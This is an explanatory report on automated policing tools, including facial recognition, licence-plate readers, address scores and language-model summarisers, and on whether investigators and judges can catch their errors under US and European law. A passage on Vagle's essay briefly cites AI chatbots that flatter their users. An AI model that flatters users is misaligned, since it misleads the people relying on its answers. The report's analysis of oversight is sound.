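# Whether investigators and judges can check automated policing

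## How automated policing tools pick out a person and where people check them

Automated policing tools are computer programs that single out a person, vehicle, address or message for police attention. This report calls each such output a flag. British developers built one of the oldest tools, the licence-plate reader, in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Some of the newest tools write an undercover officer's chat messages.

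A flag has no legal force by itself. In most designs a person must approve it, reject it or act on it before it affects anyone, which engineers call having a human in the loop. A serious case involves at least two such people: an investigator who sorts the flags, and a judge who decides whether the police may arrest or search. How much either of them can catch depends first on what the program shows them.

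### Four types of output

The simplest output is a match, which is a report that two records belong to the same car or the same person. A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate number to text, and searches for it on a hotlist of stolen or wanted vehicles. Police in Fredericksburg, Virginia, run 11 of these cameras. Watkins's *Fred Flock Cameras by the Numbers* reports 451,649 plate reads and 462 hotlist alerts there in 30 days, or about one alert per thousand reads. An officer who doubts an alert can check it by reading the plate in the photograph.

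A 2026 briefing from POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, describes how facial recognition works. Software finds the face in an image, converts its features into a row of numbers (the template), and calculates how similar that template is to others in a database. Police choose a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system disregards every similarity score below it. Live systems scan passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people and send an alert when a score clears the threshold, which some British forces set at 0.6. A retrospective search starts from a picture of an unknown suspect and returns a candidate list, which ranks the possible matches. If the threshold is low enough, the search returns a full list even when the culprit's picture is not in the database.

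*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British Home Office guide, explains that a lower match threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more strangers. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, which is independent, examined the live facial recognition algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It found that the algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1-in-6,000 chance of flagging a passer-by who was not on a watchlist of 10,000 images.

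The 1-in-6,000 figure is a risk per passer-by, whereas the false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly reports as a match. Since each passer-by goes through 10,000 comparisons, the same performance gives a false-match rate of roughly one in 60 million. An officer who receives an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, so about 0.5% were wrong. POST's own error figure of 0.0003% evidently divides the ten errors by the number of faces the cameras scanned. Crowds and poor images increase error rates, and 2025 tests of a common retrospective algorithm showed more false positives for Black and Asian faces.

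A score is an estimate of likelihood. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a program from the data company Palantir that rates from 0 to 100 how likely a person is to be at a given address, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. Such programs typically combine many facts about a person, each with its own weight. ICE has not published ELITE's formula, but the factors in an older Chicago police score are public. The University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), a survey of AI in American criminal justice, lists all eight, including age at latest arrest, narcotics arrests and incidents as a shooting victim. Chicago's police scored everyone arrested in the preceding four years, whether or not they had any history of violence, and dropped the program in 2019, partly because the scores were unreliable.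 A score of 70 is informative only if the prediction is right in about 70 of every 100 cases given that score. Checking this requires a validation study, which tests the program on cases with known answers.

Pattern alerts flag vehicles whose past movements fit a pattern that police associate with crime, such as driving to a border town at night and returning within hours. Software searches for these patterns in records from networked plate readers, which can show where a vehicle has been over days or weeks. The software either applies a rule that somebody wrote or compares the trip statistically with ordinary traffic. The search can start without a reported crime or a wanted person.

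Generated material is text that a language model writes one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities that depend on its instructions and the text so far. Such a model can chat with a suspect as an AI persona, which is a fictitious online identity. Other programs use language models to draft police reports from body-camera audio or summarise case files. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* covers several summarisers, including TimePilot, which at least a dozen American agencies use. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told the outlet that he thought such summaries were unlikely to contain invented facts and that he worried more about what they leave out.

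### When nobody can say how the program got there

The complaint that "we do not know how it reached this" covers several different situations, and they have different remedies.

Sometimes people know how a tool works but do not disclose it. The arithmetic behind an address score, for example, may be quite simple. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public account of ELITE's precise data sources, its accuracy or its safeguards for human review. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reported that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. Police also have a reason to hide the criteria for a pattern alert, since drivers who knew the criteria could avoid meeting them. A court can get undisclosed information by ordering disclosure, or at least by asking. In an Ohio homicide trial,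 the founder of Cybercheck, a program that ties people to crime scenes through their online traces, testified that its conclusions were 98.2% accurate but gave no source for the number, according to the University of Oxford.

Disclosure helps much less with a face match. A neural network learned to produce the template from example images, and no single number in the template represents a nose or a scar. Even the vendor's engineers therefore cannot tell from those numbers why two faces scored 0.7, though they could explain a plate match. They can measure how often the face-matching system errs, as the National Physical Laboratory did. Engineers also cannot tell why a language model chose particular words, but they can measure how often it errs, and anyone can read the words.

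Some records were never kept. The inspector general for the New York Police Department (NYPD) found that authorised units had failed to document their peer reviews of face matches, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The department's software also included a paintbrush tool that went beyond the editing its policy allows, and officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively. If only the edited image survives, no expert can repeat the original search. A 2025 city law requires the department to keep both the original and edited images. The equivalent records for a score or pattern alert are the data as it stood on the day, and for an AI persona they are the model's instructions, its version and the complete chat log.

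### One flag, from search to trial

Suppose a shop camera films a burglar, and the police have a clear still but no name. They run a retrospective search.

The people with the most influence over the candidate list never see the case. A vendor trains the algorithm, and police managers, who can see test results and officers' complaints, choose the database and the threshold. Managers can exclude weak matches from every search by setting the threshold high. British police chiefs tried this in 2024, after tests showed that the national database's algorithm returned more false positives for some demographic groups. The higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches. The chiefs' council lowered it again after feedback from officers, later in the same month it had announced the change, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition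 helps*.

An investigator then reviews the list. In England and Wales, a specially trained operator compares the still with the returned images and decides whether any match. At the FBI, trained examiners who are independent of the case team do this work. The NYPD requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before a candidate goes to the detective. Each of these people can reject every face on the list. The comparison is difficult because the software chose the candidates for their resemblance to the person in the still, so even the wrong ones may look like a match. Reviewers may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, objects to the order of the work: "We've never started with an answer and made people work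 backwards," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. The review also does not always happen. The NYPD Intelligence Division's records marked about a third of its searches in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review, although the inspector general found the written requirement ambiguous.

The next check is corroboration, meaning evidence against the suspect that officers obtained independently of the flag. Detectives might check where the candidate's phone was that night, compare fingerprints from the till, or ask the candidate's employer about shifts. They see far more than the operator did, and they can drop the lead. Police policy on both sides of the Atlantic effectively requires this step. The NYPD treats a match as a lead, not as grounds for arrest, and the FBI forbids its use as sole proof of identity. But HMICFRS,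 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

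To get a warrant, the police then apply to a judge. An officer swears an affidavit, a written statement of the facts, and the judge normally decides from that statement without hearing from the suspect. The judge can reject the application, ask the officer for more information, or narrow what the police may search. The judge does not normally see the candidate list, the threshold or the other faces that scored nearly as high, unless the officer chose to describe them.

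At trial, defence lawyers can demand records and question the officers, the judge can exclude evidence, and the jury can acquit. But if police used a tool's flag only as a lead, it may never come up. Experts told The Record that it was far from certain that judges and juries would hear about AI summaries. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so no jury weighs the evidence. Tranquility AI, which makes TimePilot, advertises to prosecutors that the product shortens plea negotiations from 30 days to three.

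### What the law asks for, and when no judge is involved

American law requires stronger evidence for greater intrusions. To stop someone briefly, police need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to possible crime. To make an arrest or get a search warrant (a judge's written permission to search), they need probable cause, which means a fair probability of crime or of finding evidence. Neither standard is defined as a percentage, so a numerical score is awkward to use. Probable cause must rest on facts about the individual, and Biometric Update argues that a likelihood score alone does not establish that a person is inside a particular house at a particular time.

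The European counterpart is prior judicial authorisation, which requires a judge to approve an intrusive measure before the police carry it out. In much of continental Europe, police need this approval to search a home, except in emergencies, when they may act first and a judge reviews the measure afterwards. The judge considers whether there is enough suspicion and whether the measure is necessary and proportionate to the offence. In England and Wales, magistrates issue search warrants, but an officer may arrest someone without a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect them of an offence and the arrest is necessary. The burglary suspect in the example could therefore be in custody before any judge knew about the match.

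Stops are quicker still, and no judge approves a roadside stop in advance, whether it follows a hotlist hit or an alert about unusual driving. With live facial recognition, an officer near the camera compares two pictures and decides on the spot. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that in February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist picture of his brother, and that officers stopped and questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. American police may also arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have probable cause, and a judge reviews the arrest only afterwards. ICE officers use the address score to decide whether to visit a home with an administrative warrant, which an immigration official signs rather than a judge. If a stop leads to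 no charge, the trial court never sees it either.

### The scale in 2026

British police make more than 300,000 requests a year for retrospective facial recognition searches. Live facial recognition cameras scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, and the Home Office planned to buy 40 more camera vans. The New York Police Department's main facial recognition unit ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025.

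Plate readers work on a larger scale. Flock Safety, the leading American vendor, claims over 120,000 cameras, and Pew Research Center cites outside counts ranging from about 110,000 to 175,000. *A Defense Attorney Playbook For Challenging Flock Evidence* (Lerer, 2026) reports that over 5,000 police agencies work with the company. Atlanta officials audited 115,578 plate searches by city police since the start of 2026 and marked roughly 79 for a closer look, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). The audit looked for officers who misused the system and did not test whether the alerts were right.

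The results of all this activity are much less clear. Flock's chief executive said its technology helped solve over a million crimes in 2025. CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) found no adequate support for the claim, and a company spokesman restated it, saying the technology had supported about a million "investigations and incidents". Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests during those operations. The British government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their retrospective search records, but 22 forces sent in incomplete figures or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition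 searches, watchdog warns*.

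## The argument that investigators and judges are a sufficient check

Defenders of automated policing usually concede that software makes mistakes but rely on people to catch them. In 2025 Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent five months in jail after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. The manufacturer responded that trained officers must independently corroborate the software's results, as the law professor Jeffrey Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026). Courts have reasoned similarly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score at sentencing because they remained free to depart from it, according to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

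Applied to police flags, this defence has five premises:

1. Investigators can tell good flags from bad ones.
2. They actually do so, even on busy days.
3. The judge sees the facts that matter.
4. The judge can assess those facts without technical knowledge.
5. The judge is free to refuse.

Investigators can find out things the software has no access to, such as where the candidate was on the day of the crime. Lipps could prove she was in Tennessee, and Vagle thinks basic police work would have established this before her arrest. People sometimes catch a program's errors. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. Investigators also have reasons to check the software's leads, since a false lead wastes their time and a wrongful arrest can bring discipline.

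The argument for relying on judges comes from constitutional law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a leading case on tips from informants, the majority held that an affidavit must give the judge enough information to decide whether there is probable cause. The judge's approval "cannot be a mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others." Unlike the officer, the judge is not competing to solve the crime, and may refuse to draw the inferences that the police want or ask for further assurances.

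The check can work even if neither the investigator nor the judge is perfect. If each misses some bad flags but they miss different ones, few will get past both.

Judges have long reviewed accusations that nobody could fully explain. This supports the premise about technical knowledge, which at first looks the weakest because nobody can explain an individual face match.

### Informants and drug dogs

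The *Gates* case began in May 1978, when somebody wrote anonymously to the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, that Lance and Susan Gates sold drugs. According to the letter, she would drive their car to Florida, and he would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the trunk. The police did not know how the writer knew this, but they confirmed that Lance Gates flew to Florida, spent a night in a motel room in his wife's name and set off north by car the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant based on the letter and these observations, and officers found marijuana.

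The Illinois courts threw out the evidence under a test that required police to show both how an informant knew the facts and why anyone should believe him. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that test. A judge now asks whether everything in the affidavit, taken together, shows a fair probability of finding evidence, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The court gave an example that closely fits software. If an informant has an unusually good record of predicting certain crimes, his failure to explain how he knows does not rule out a warrant. The majority called probable cause a "practical, nontechnical conception" and noted that people who are neither lawyers nor judges have long issued warrants.

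Thirty years later, in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), the court applied this reasoning to a drug-detection dog. Aldo, a German shepherd, could detect five drugs. During a traffic stop in 2006, he signalled at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. Officer William Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs, but did find ingredients for methamphetamine. Aldo signalled at the same truck during a later stop, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that police needed records of how often a dog had been wrong on patrol, but Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

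The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that patrol records are usually a poor measure of accuracy, because officers rarely learn about the drugs a dog misses, and an alert to a car without drugs may be a correct response to a lingering smell. In a controlled test, the examiner knows where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The defence can argue that the test was too easy, that the handler prompted the dog, or that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions.

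None of this required the justices to understand how a dog's nose works. The same questions have counterparts in facial recognition. The controlled test corresponds to a validation study, a handler who prompts the dog to an investigator who edits the suspect's picture before searching, and unfamiliar conditions to a dim, blurred still. A judge can ask about all of these in ordinary English. Courts take a similar approach to expert witnesses, whose methods few judges could carry out themselves.

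### Where the comparison with dogs breaks down

Wheetley trained with Aldo for four hours a week, hiding drugs in some vehicles or buildings and none in others. The state brought the training logs to court. Police who buy a program such as Cybercheck may have no equivalent records to bring. Vagle objects that AI companies control what outsiders can learn about their products. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* adds that when governments buy AI from private vendors, it becomes even harder for the public to know what its government is doing.

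The privacy group EPIC anticipated the difficulty in its brief in *Harris* and called for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of future investigative techniques. More recently, Tech Policy Press' *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement* called for independent evaluation of the AI systems that police use.

This objection is serious, but it does not apply to every tool. The National Physical Laboratory's examination of live facial recognition was much like a dog's certification. It was arguably more informative because it produced error rates, while Aldo's logs rated him as performing "satisfactorily" on a scale with only two grades. Where a study like this exists, the comparison with dogs is fairly sound. Where a vendor keeps its error rates secret, the software is more like an informant with no known track record, and the police need other evidence.

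Some tools, such as pattern alerts, are hard to test. An examiner can test other tools by hiding drugs in a car or adding known faces to a database. To test a pattern alert, the examiner would need a large group of drivers and would have to know what each was doing, but police seldom learn what the drivers they never stopped were carrying.

Harris also had a lawyer, who under the court's rule could question the handler and call defence experts at a hearing. Harris lost partly because his lawyer did not contest the quality of Aldo's training there. A warrant application normally involves no such hearing. Under *Gates*, a later court asks only whether the first judge had a "substantial basis" for the decision, rather than deciding the question afresh.

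The defence can challenge a flag later only if it knows there was one. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, quotes advice to officers from a Chicago police training slide: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." He also describes traffic stops that involved parallel construction, in which police build a second account of how they found a suspect to keep the original source out of the record. The software's role emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. If the affidavit omits the flag, even a judge with technical expertise cannot ask how reliable it was.

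If the affidavit does mention the flag, the judge can look to *Gates*, where the majority repeated an earlier ruling that police cannot get a warrant merely by swearing that a credible person gave them reliable information. An affidavit stating only that reliable software identified the suspect has much the same defect.

The case also helps show what counts as corroboration. The letter impressed the court because it predicted travel plans that an outsider was unlikely to know. A face match contains no such predictions. An officer who confirms that the candidate has the same jawline and hair as the man in the still adds little, because that resemblance is not independent of the match.

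### What the academic critics claim

Green challenges the assumption that reviewers catch errors. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on every output. People with real discretion often follow algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right. Policies that require meaningful involvement tend to call for reviewers who understand the algorithm, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

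Green also concludes that the promise of human review lets agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. One of his main examples is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court said that risk scores could inform a sentence but not determine it, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one anyway. Green finds this circular, since there is no reason to consult a score that may never change a decision. If a score may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion does not show that it was.

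Green also points to the well-known irony of automation that organisations adopt software because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to catch its errors. This is a strong objection to relying on an operator who compares two faces by eye, but a weaker one to relying on a detective who checks an alibi, because the detective has different evidence and is not repeating the software's task. Much of Green's evidence also concerns risk scores, which predict what someone will do. A face match is already right or wrong when the investigator receives it, and further investigation can often show which.

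Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an engineers' phrase for dividing up work ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Lawmakers fall into the trap when they notice a weakness in the machine and add a person to make up for it, as though the strengths of the two would add together. In practice, the combination creates problems of its own, such as automation bias. The three law professors take no side on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree about it.

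Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. A person can succeed in one role and fail in another. For example, a warrant judge might give reasons for every decision and slow the police down considerably but catch hardly any wrong matches. Crootof and colleagues want the law to specify which role the person has and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as models for which they point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

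Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, studied who takes the blame when automated systems fail. She calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame for a failure largely outside their control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man after an incorrect face match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the companies and the chief's department had chosen to put the system into use.

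Other critics of police technology have made similar complaints. After a false alert in Baltimore County, Stewart's *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis* called for "accountability from the top, not blame assigned at the bottom." The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says the police supplier Axon promises a great deal for its AI products but leaves officers responsible for anything that goes wrong.

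Blaming officers may not make review worse, because an officer who expects to take the blame has a reason to check carefully. But officers usually cannot change the threshold or order a validation study, and the managers who can do these things have less reason to if they expect officers to take the blame.

Vagle is more concerned with how the software affects the officer's thinking. He uses the term "cognitive surrender", from a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, for people who let an AI system's output replace their own judgement. He argues that a tool which returns a single "best" answer encourages this, because users stop looking at the rest of the evidence. He also thinks police departments can escape responsibility by blaming the machine, whereas in Elish's account the operator takes the blame for it.

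Vagle's essay describes a plausible mechanism and a disturbing case, but it does not measure how often investigators surrender their judgement. Some of his evidence concerns chatbots that flatter their users, which tells us little about face matching. He also holds that fully evaluating a tool requires knowing its inner workings as well as its performance. This seems right for engineers who need to find out why a system failed. But if *Harris* is a good guide, a judge deciding on a warrant needs less, since test results were enough for the Court to trust Aldo, the drug dog in that case.

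### Five conditions of substantive review

These criticisms suggest a distinction between substantive review, which can change the outcome and does so when the flag is wrong, and nominal review, which formally takes place but does not correct wrong flags. To review substantively, a person needs information, competence, time, authority and independence.

The information that investigators and judges need includes whether there was a flag, how often such flags are wrong, and what evidence points the other way. Both can lack it. Laperruque describes an ICE officer who testified in an Oregon case that a raid was based on a lead from ELITE, the address-scoring program, but who did not know what data the program had used.

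Reviewers need different skills depending on their job. An operator has to be good at comparing unfamiliar faces, which is a separate skill from knowing how the software works. A detective has to know what counts as corroboration. A judge has to understand why a program with a very low error rate can still produce mostly wrong candidate matches.

Lack of time is a problem whenever checking a program's output takes much longer than accepting it. The ACLU doubts that the average person will check carefully during a busy day. Axon's report-writing program, Draft One, can deliberately insert nonsense into its drafts so that officers have to read them before filing, but the ACLU says that police often do not use the company's safeguards.

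Authority means that the reviewer can reject a flag and that the rejection is binding. American judges have this power under *Gates*, but an agency's rules can take it away from officers. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his committee that they treated a match from the agency's Mobile Fortify app as "definitive". He said officers could ignore even a birth certificate if the app indicated that someone was not a citizen.

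An independent reviewer reaches a conclusion from the evidence, not from someone else's approval. A judge who is separate from the police can still lack this independence if the affidavit contains only the officer's confidence in the match. Green mentions a promising technique, which is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

Each of these conditions is necessary, however well the others are met. A judge who is completely free to refuse but has no information about the flag has no reason to refuse. Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to test whether laypeople, and then practitioners, can oversee it, and publish its justification for the public to approve.

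### A worked example

An invented case shows how much difference independence can make. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces, using software with a false-match rate of one in a million. The search will return about 10 people who are not the culprit. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and the software finds him 95% of the time when he is, the search will also return an average of 0.475 correct candidates (0.5 × 0.95). So only about 4.5% of candidates (0.475 out of 10.475) will be the culprit.

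This is not an absurdly pessimistic figure. Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's system was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green.

Now suppose an investigator reviews the candidates, removing 90% of the wrong ones and keeping 95% of the right ones. The remaining candidates go to a judge. An equally good, independent judge would again remove 90% of the wrong candidates and keep 95% of the right ones. A judge who follows the investigator would approve every candidate the investigator kept. The table shows the results for 1,000 searches.

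| Stage | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Share that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software's list | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| After the investigator | 451 | 1,000 | 31% |
| After an equally good, independent judge | 429 | 100 | 81% |
| After a judge who follows the investigator | 451 | 1,000 | 31% |

The calculation is simpler in terms of odds. Each independent reviewer lets through 95% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 9.5. The odds rise from 0.0475 to about 0.45 after the investigator, and to about 4.3 after the judge. If the judge just follows the investigator, the odds stay at about 0.45.

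In an intermediate case, the judge keeps 95% of the right candidates but removes only half of the wrong ones, which raises the share that are right from 31% to 46%. *Gates* left open the legal question of whether either figure amounts to a fair probability.

The 81% figure is hard to reach in practice. The wrong candidates who pass the investigator's review are likely to be those who look most like the culprit, so a judge who compares the same two pictures will probably make the same mistakes. Corroboration is therefore important to both reviews, because the judge needs a different type of evidence and the investigator usually has to supply it.

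The example also shows the danger of applying *Harris* too literally to a large database. More than 95% of the candidates would be wrong before human review, but a judge who looked only at the controlled test's error rate of one in a million might assume that the match was almost certainly right. If police used the same software to search only 100,000 faces, and the culprit was just as likely to be among them, there would be about 0.1 wrong candidates per search, and about 83% of candidates would be right before human review.

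So a judge needs to know how many faces the police searched and the false-match rate at the threshold they used, preferably for pictures of similar quality. The judge also needs a rough estimate of how likely the culprit is to be in the database, and how often the software finds people who are in it. To give weight to the investigator's review, the judge needs to know how many wrong candidates investigators reject in such reviews and how many right ones they keep. Police could measure this in much the same way that Wheetley tested Aldo, by giving investigators candidate lists for which the tester already knows the answer. The judge also needs to know what evidence the police have besides the match. An officer could put all of this in an affidavit, and the judge could assess it without reading any code.

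## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Few laws require an officer to give a judge the figures in that example, and even fewer set a standard for how well the judge or the investigator must use them. Most laws in this area are presence rules, which require a person to take part in a decision. A performance rule would require that person to catch wrong flags and require somebody to measure how many they catch. Lawmakers blur the difference by using words like "effective" and "meaningful" in presence rules.

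### Bans on decisions by software alone

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on how police handle personal data, is a typical presence rule. The text, which the British government's legislation site publishes as *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires EU countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a harmful legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it gives people at least a right to human intervention. The person who intervenes works for the "controller", which here means the police. Article 11 does not specify what that person must know or require anyone to measure how well they do.

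The ban on solely automated decisions rarely applies to policing. In *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, its guidance on the British version of the rule, the data protection regulator (ICO) explains that police rarely make such decisions with an adverse outcome. An officer nearly always decides whether a flag leads to an arrest. When live facial recognition cameras confused Shaun Thompson with his brother, for example, officers decided to stop him, so the decision was probably not "solely" automated. Palmiotto (2024), in *When is a decision automated*, found the same gap in migration and asylum cases. She argues that the legal categories do not fit software that assists officials without replacing them.

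One way to close the gap is to disregard reviewers who could not have changed the decision. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* summarises regulators' guidance on a similar rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Under that guidance, a reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. These requirements cover authority and information, and arguably competence.

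The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took another route in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. The bank made the final decision, so SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied information. A December 2023 essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, acknowledges that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision. The court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent the GDPR and leave a gap in legal protection.

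The GDPR does not govern criminal investigations, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has similar wording, so a court could extend the reasoning to the police. If a European police force told its officers to treat a face match as "definitive", as ICE officials reportedly did with Mobile Fortify, the match itself might count as the decision.

The SCHUFA test has the advantage that somebody can count how often reviewers follow the software. But high agreement does not prove that the review is a formality. More than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so a careful officer would have accepted nearly all of them. A better measure is how often reviewers accept incorrect alerts.

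Similarly, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful" or require anyone to test reviewers.

The same Act made the definition more important by relaxing the ban. British police used to need legal authority for any significant decision that software made alone. They now need it, or the person's explicit consent, mainly when the decision uses sensitive data such as biometrics. For other automated decisions, the police must inform the person, hear their objections and offer human intervention. The police can skip these steps if following them would harm an investigation, but a person must then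 reconsider the decision as soon as practicable and be meaningfully involved in doing so.

### The AI Act's rules for operators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a fuller description of a competent reviewer. Its strictest general requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include facial recognition and some other police tools. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the police force that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

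On paper, the law provides for information, competence and authority. "Support" could include enough time to check each flag, but the law sets no limit on caseloads. It is also unclear how much proof of effectiveness regulators will expect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist might check whether the screen has a button for rejecting a match, while an experimenter would show operators some wrong matches and count how many they rejected. The word "effectively" in Article 14 fits the experiment better, but the article does not require one.

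Article 14 adds a stricter rule for facial recognition and other systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But under an explanatory passage in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two can be the system's operator, both can work for the same organisation, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

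Two checks of the same pictures are not fully independent, and comparing faces is hard. In an article for the University of Reading, the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray report error rates of up to 34% on standard tests in which people compare two faces. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would help, but Article 14 does not say whether "separately" requires this.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. An EU country can therefore exempt its police by statute, though they would still have the general duty of oversight.

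Even that duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 for police systems until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the design sooner. A facial recognition program that a force bought in 2026 could run for almost four years before the rules applied to it.

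The amending law also weakened a general duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers were concerned about the burden on small companies, but the change covers police forces too. The separate requirement for competent overseers remains, with its later start date.

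If a police force ignores these rules, the consequences depend largely on its country, because national lawmakers set the penalties and decide how far regulators can fine public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in 2026 that several countries had still not appointed the authorities meant to supervise certain AI systems. The Act does not specify whether a criminal court must exclude a match that nobody verified.

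### When European police need authorisation

Stricter rules have applied to live facial recognition since February 2025, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* sets out their text. Police in the EU may use live facial recognition in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent serious and specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first have passed a law allowing it.

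Each use then needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The police must present objective evidence or clear indications that the operation is necessary and proportionate, and must limit how long it lasts, what area it covers and whom they look for. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but under the European Commission's *Recital 35* they should explain why they could not apply earlier. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and the results.

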